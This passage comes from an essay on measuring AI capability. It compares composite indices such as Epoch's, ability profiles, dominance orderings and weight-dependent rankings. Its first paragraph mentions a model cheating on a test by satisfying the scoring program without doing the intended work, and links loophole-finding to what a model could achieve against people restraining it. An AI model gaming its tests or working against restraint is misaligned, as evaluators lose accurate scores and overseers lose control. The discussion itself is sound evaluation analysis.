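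A model that cheats on a test meets the criterion in the scoring program but not the one its testers intended. We should count cheating as failure if we want to know how much work we can hand over to the model. But its ability to find loopholes should count if we want to know what it might achieve against people trying to restrain it. More tests wouldn't produce a single correct score, because these are different questions.

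### Living without a single scale

We might accept an index as useful without believing that it measures a natural quantity, as economists do with the cost of living. A price index combines the prices of bread, rent and train tickets, weighted by what people buy. If the weights are public, someone who never takes the train can calculate her own index. Epoch's index is similarly useful for following progress over several years, though its weights come from a statistical fit and the choice of benchmarks rather than from what people need.

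A profile keeps the scores for different abilities separate. This is better for choosing a system for a particular job, because a high score in programming can't obscure a low score in reading scans. It is less convenient for anyone who has to make one decision about a whole system, such as a regulator deciding which models need extra checks. Somebody also has to choose which abilities to list, and Burnell and colleagues found different ones from Ruan and colleagues.

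A more cautious approach ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good at every task and better at some. This requires no weights, but it ranks no system above another when the tasks include all possible environments. Leike and Hutter proved that for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice at the point where they first differ and punishes the second's. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent is at least as good as the other at every task.

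This ordering can work on a short list of tasks, but it soon becomes hard to satisfy as the list grows. If two systems are equally likely to win each of ten independent tasks, the chance that one of them wins all ten is only 1 in 512. A general factor makes it more likely that one system wins every task, which is why we can confidently rank a current model above one from several years ago. But a tiny loss on one unimportant task, perhaps due to chance, is enough to prevent a ranking.

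A ranking is often more useful when it states which weights would change the order. Suppose one system scores 90 on programming and 60 on medicine, while another scores 70 on both. The first is better for anyone who gives programming more than a third of the weight. A software company and a hospital can therefore agree on the scores but buy different systems because they weight the tasks differently.
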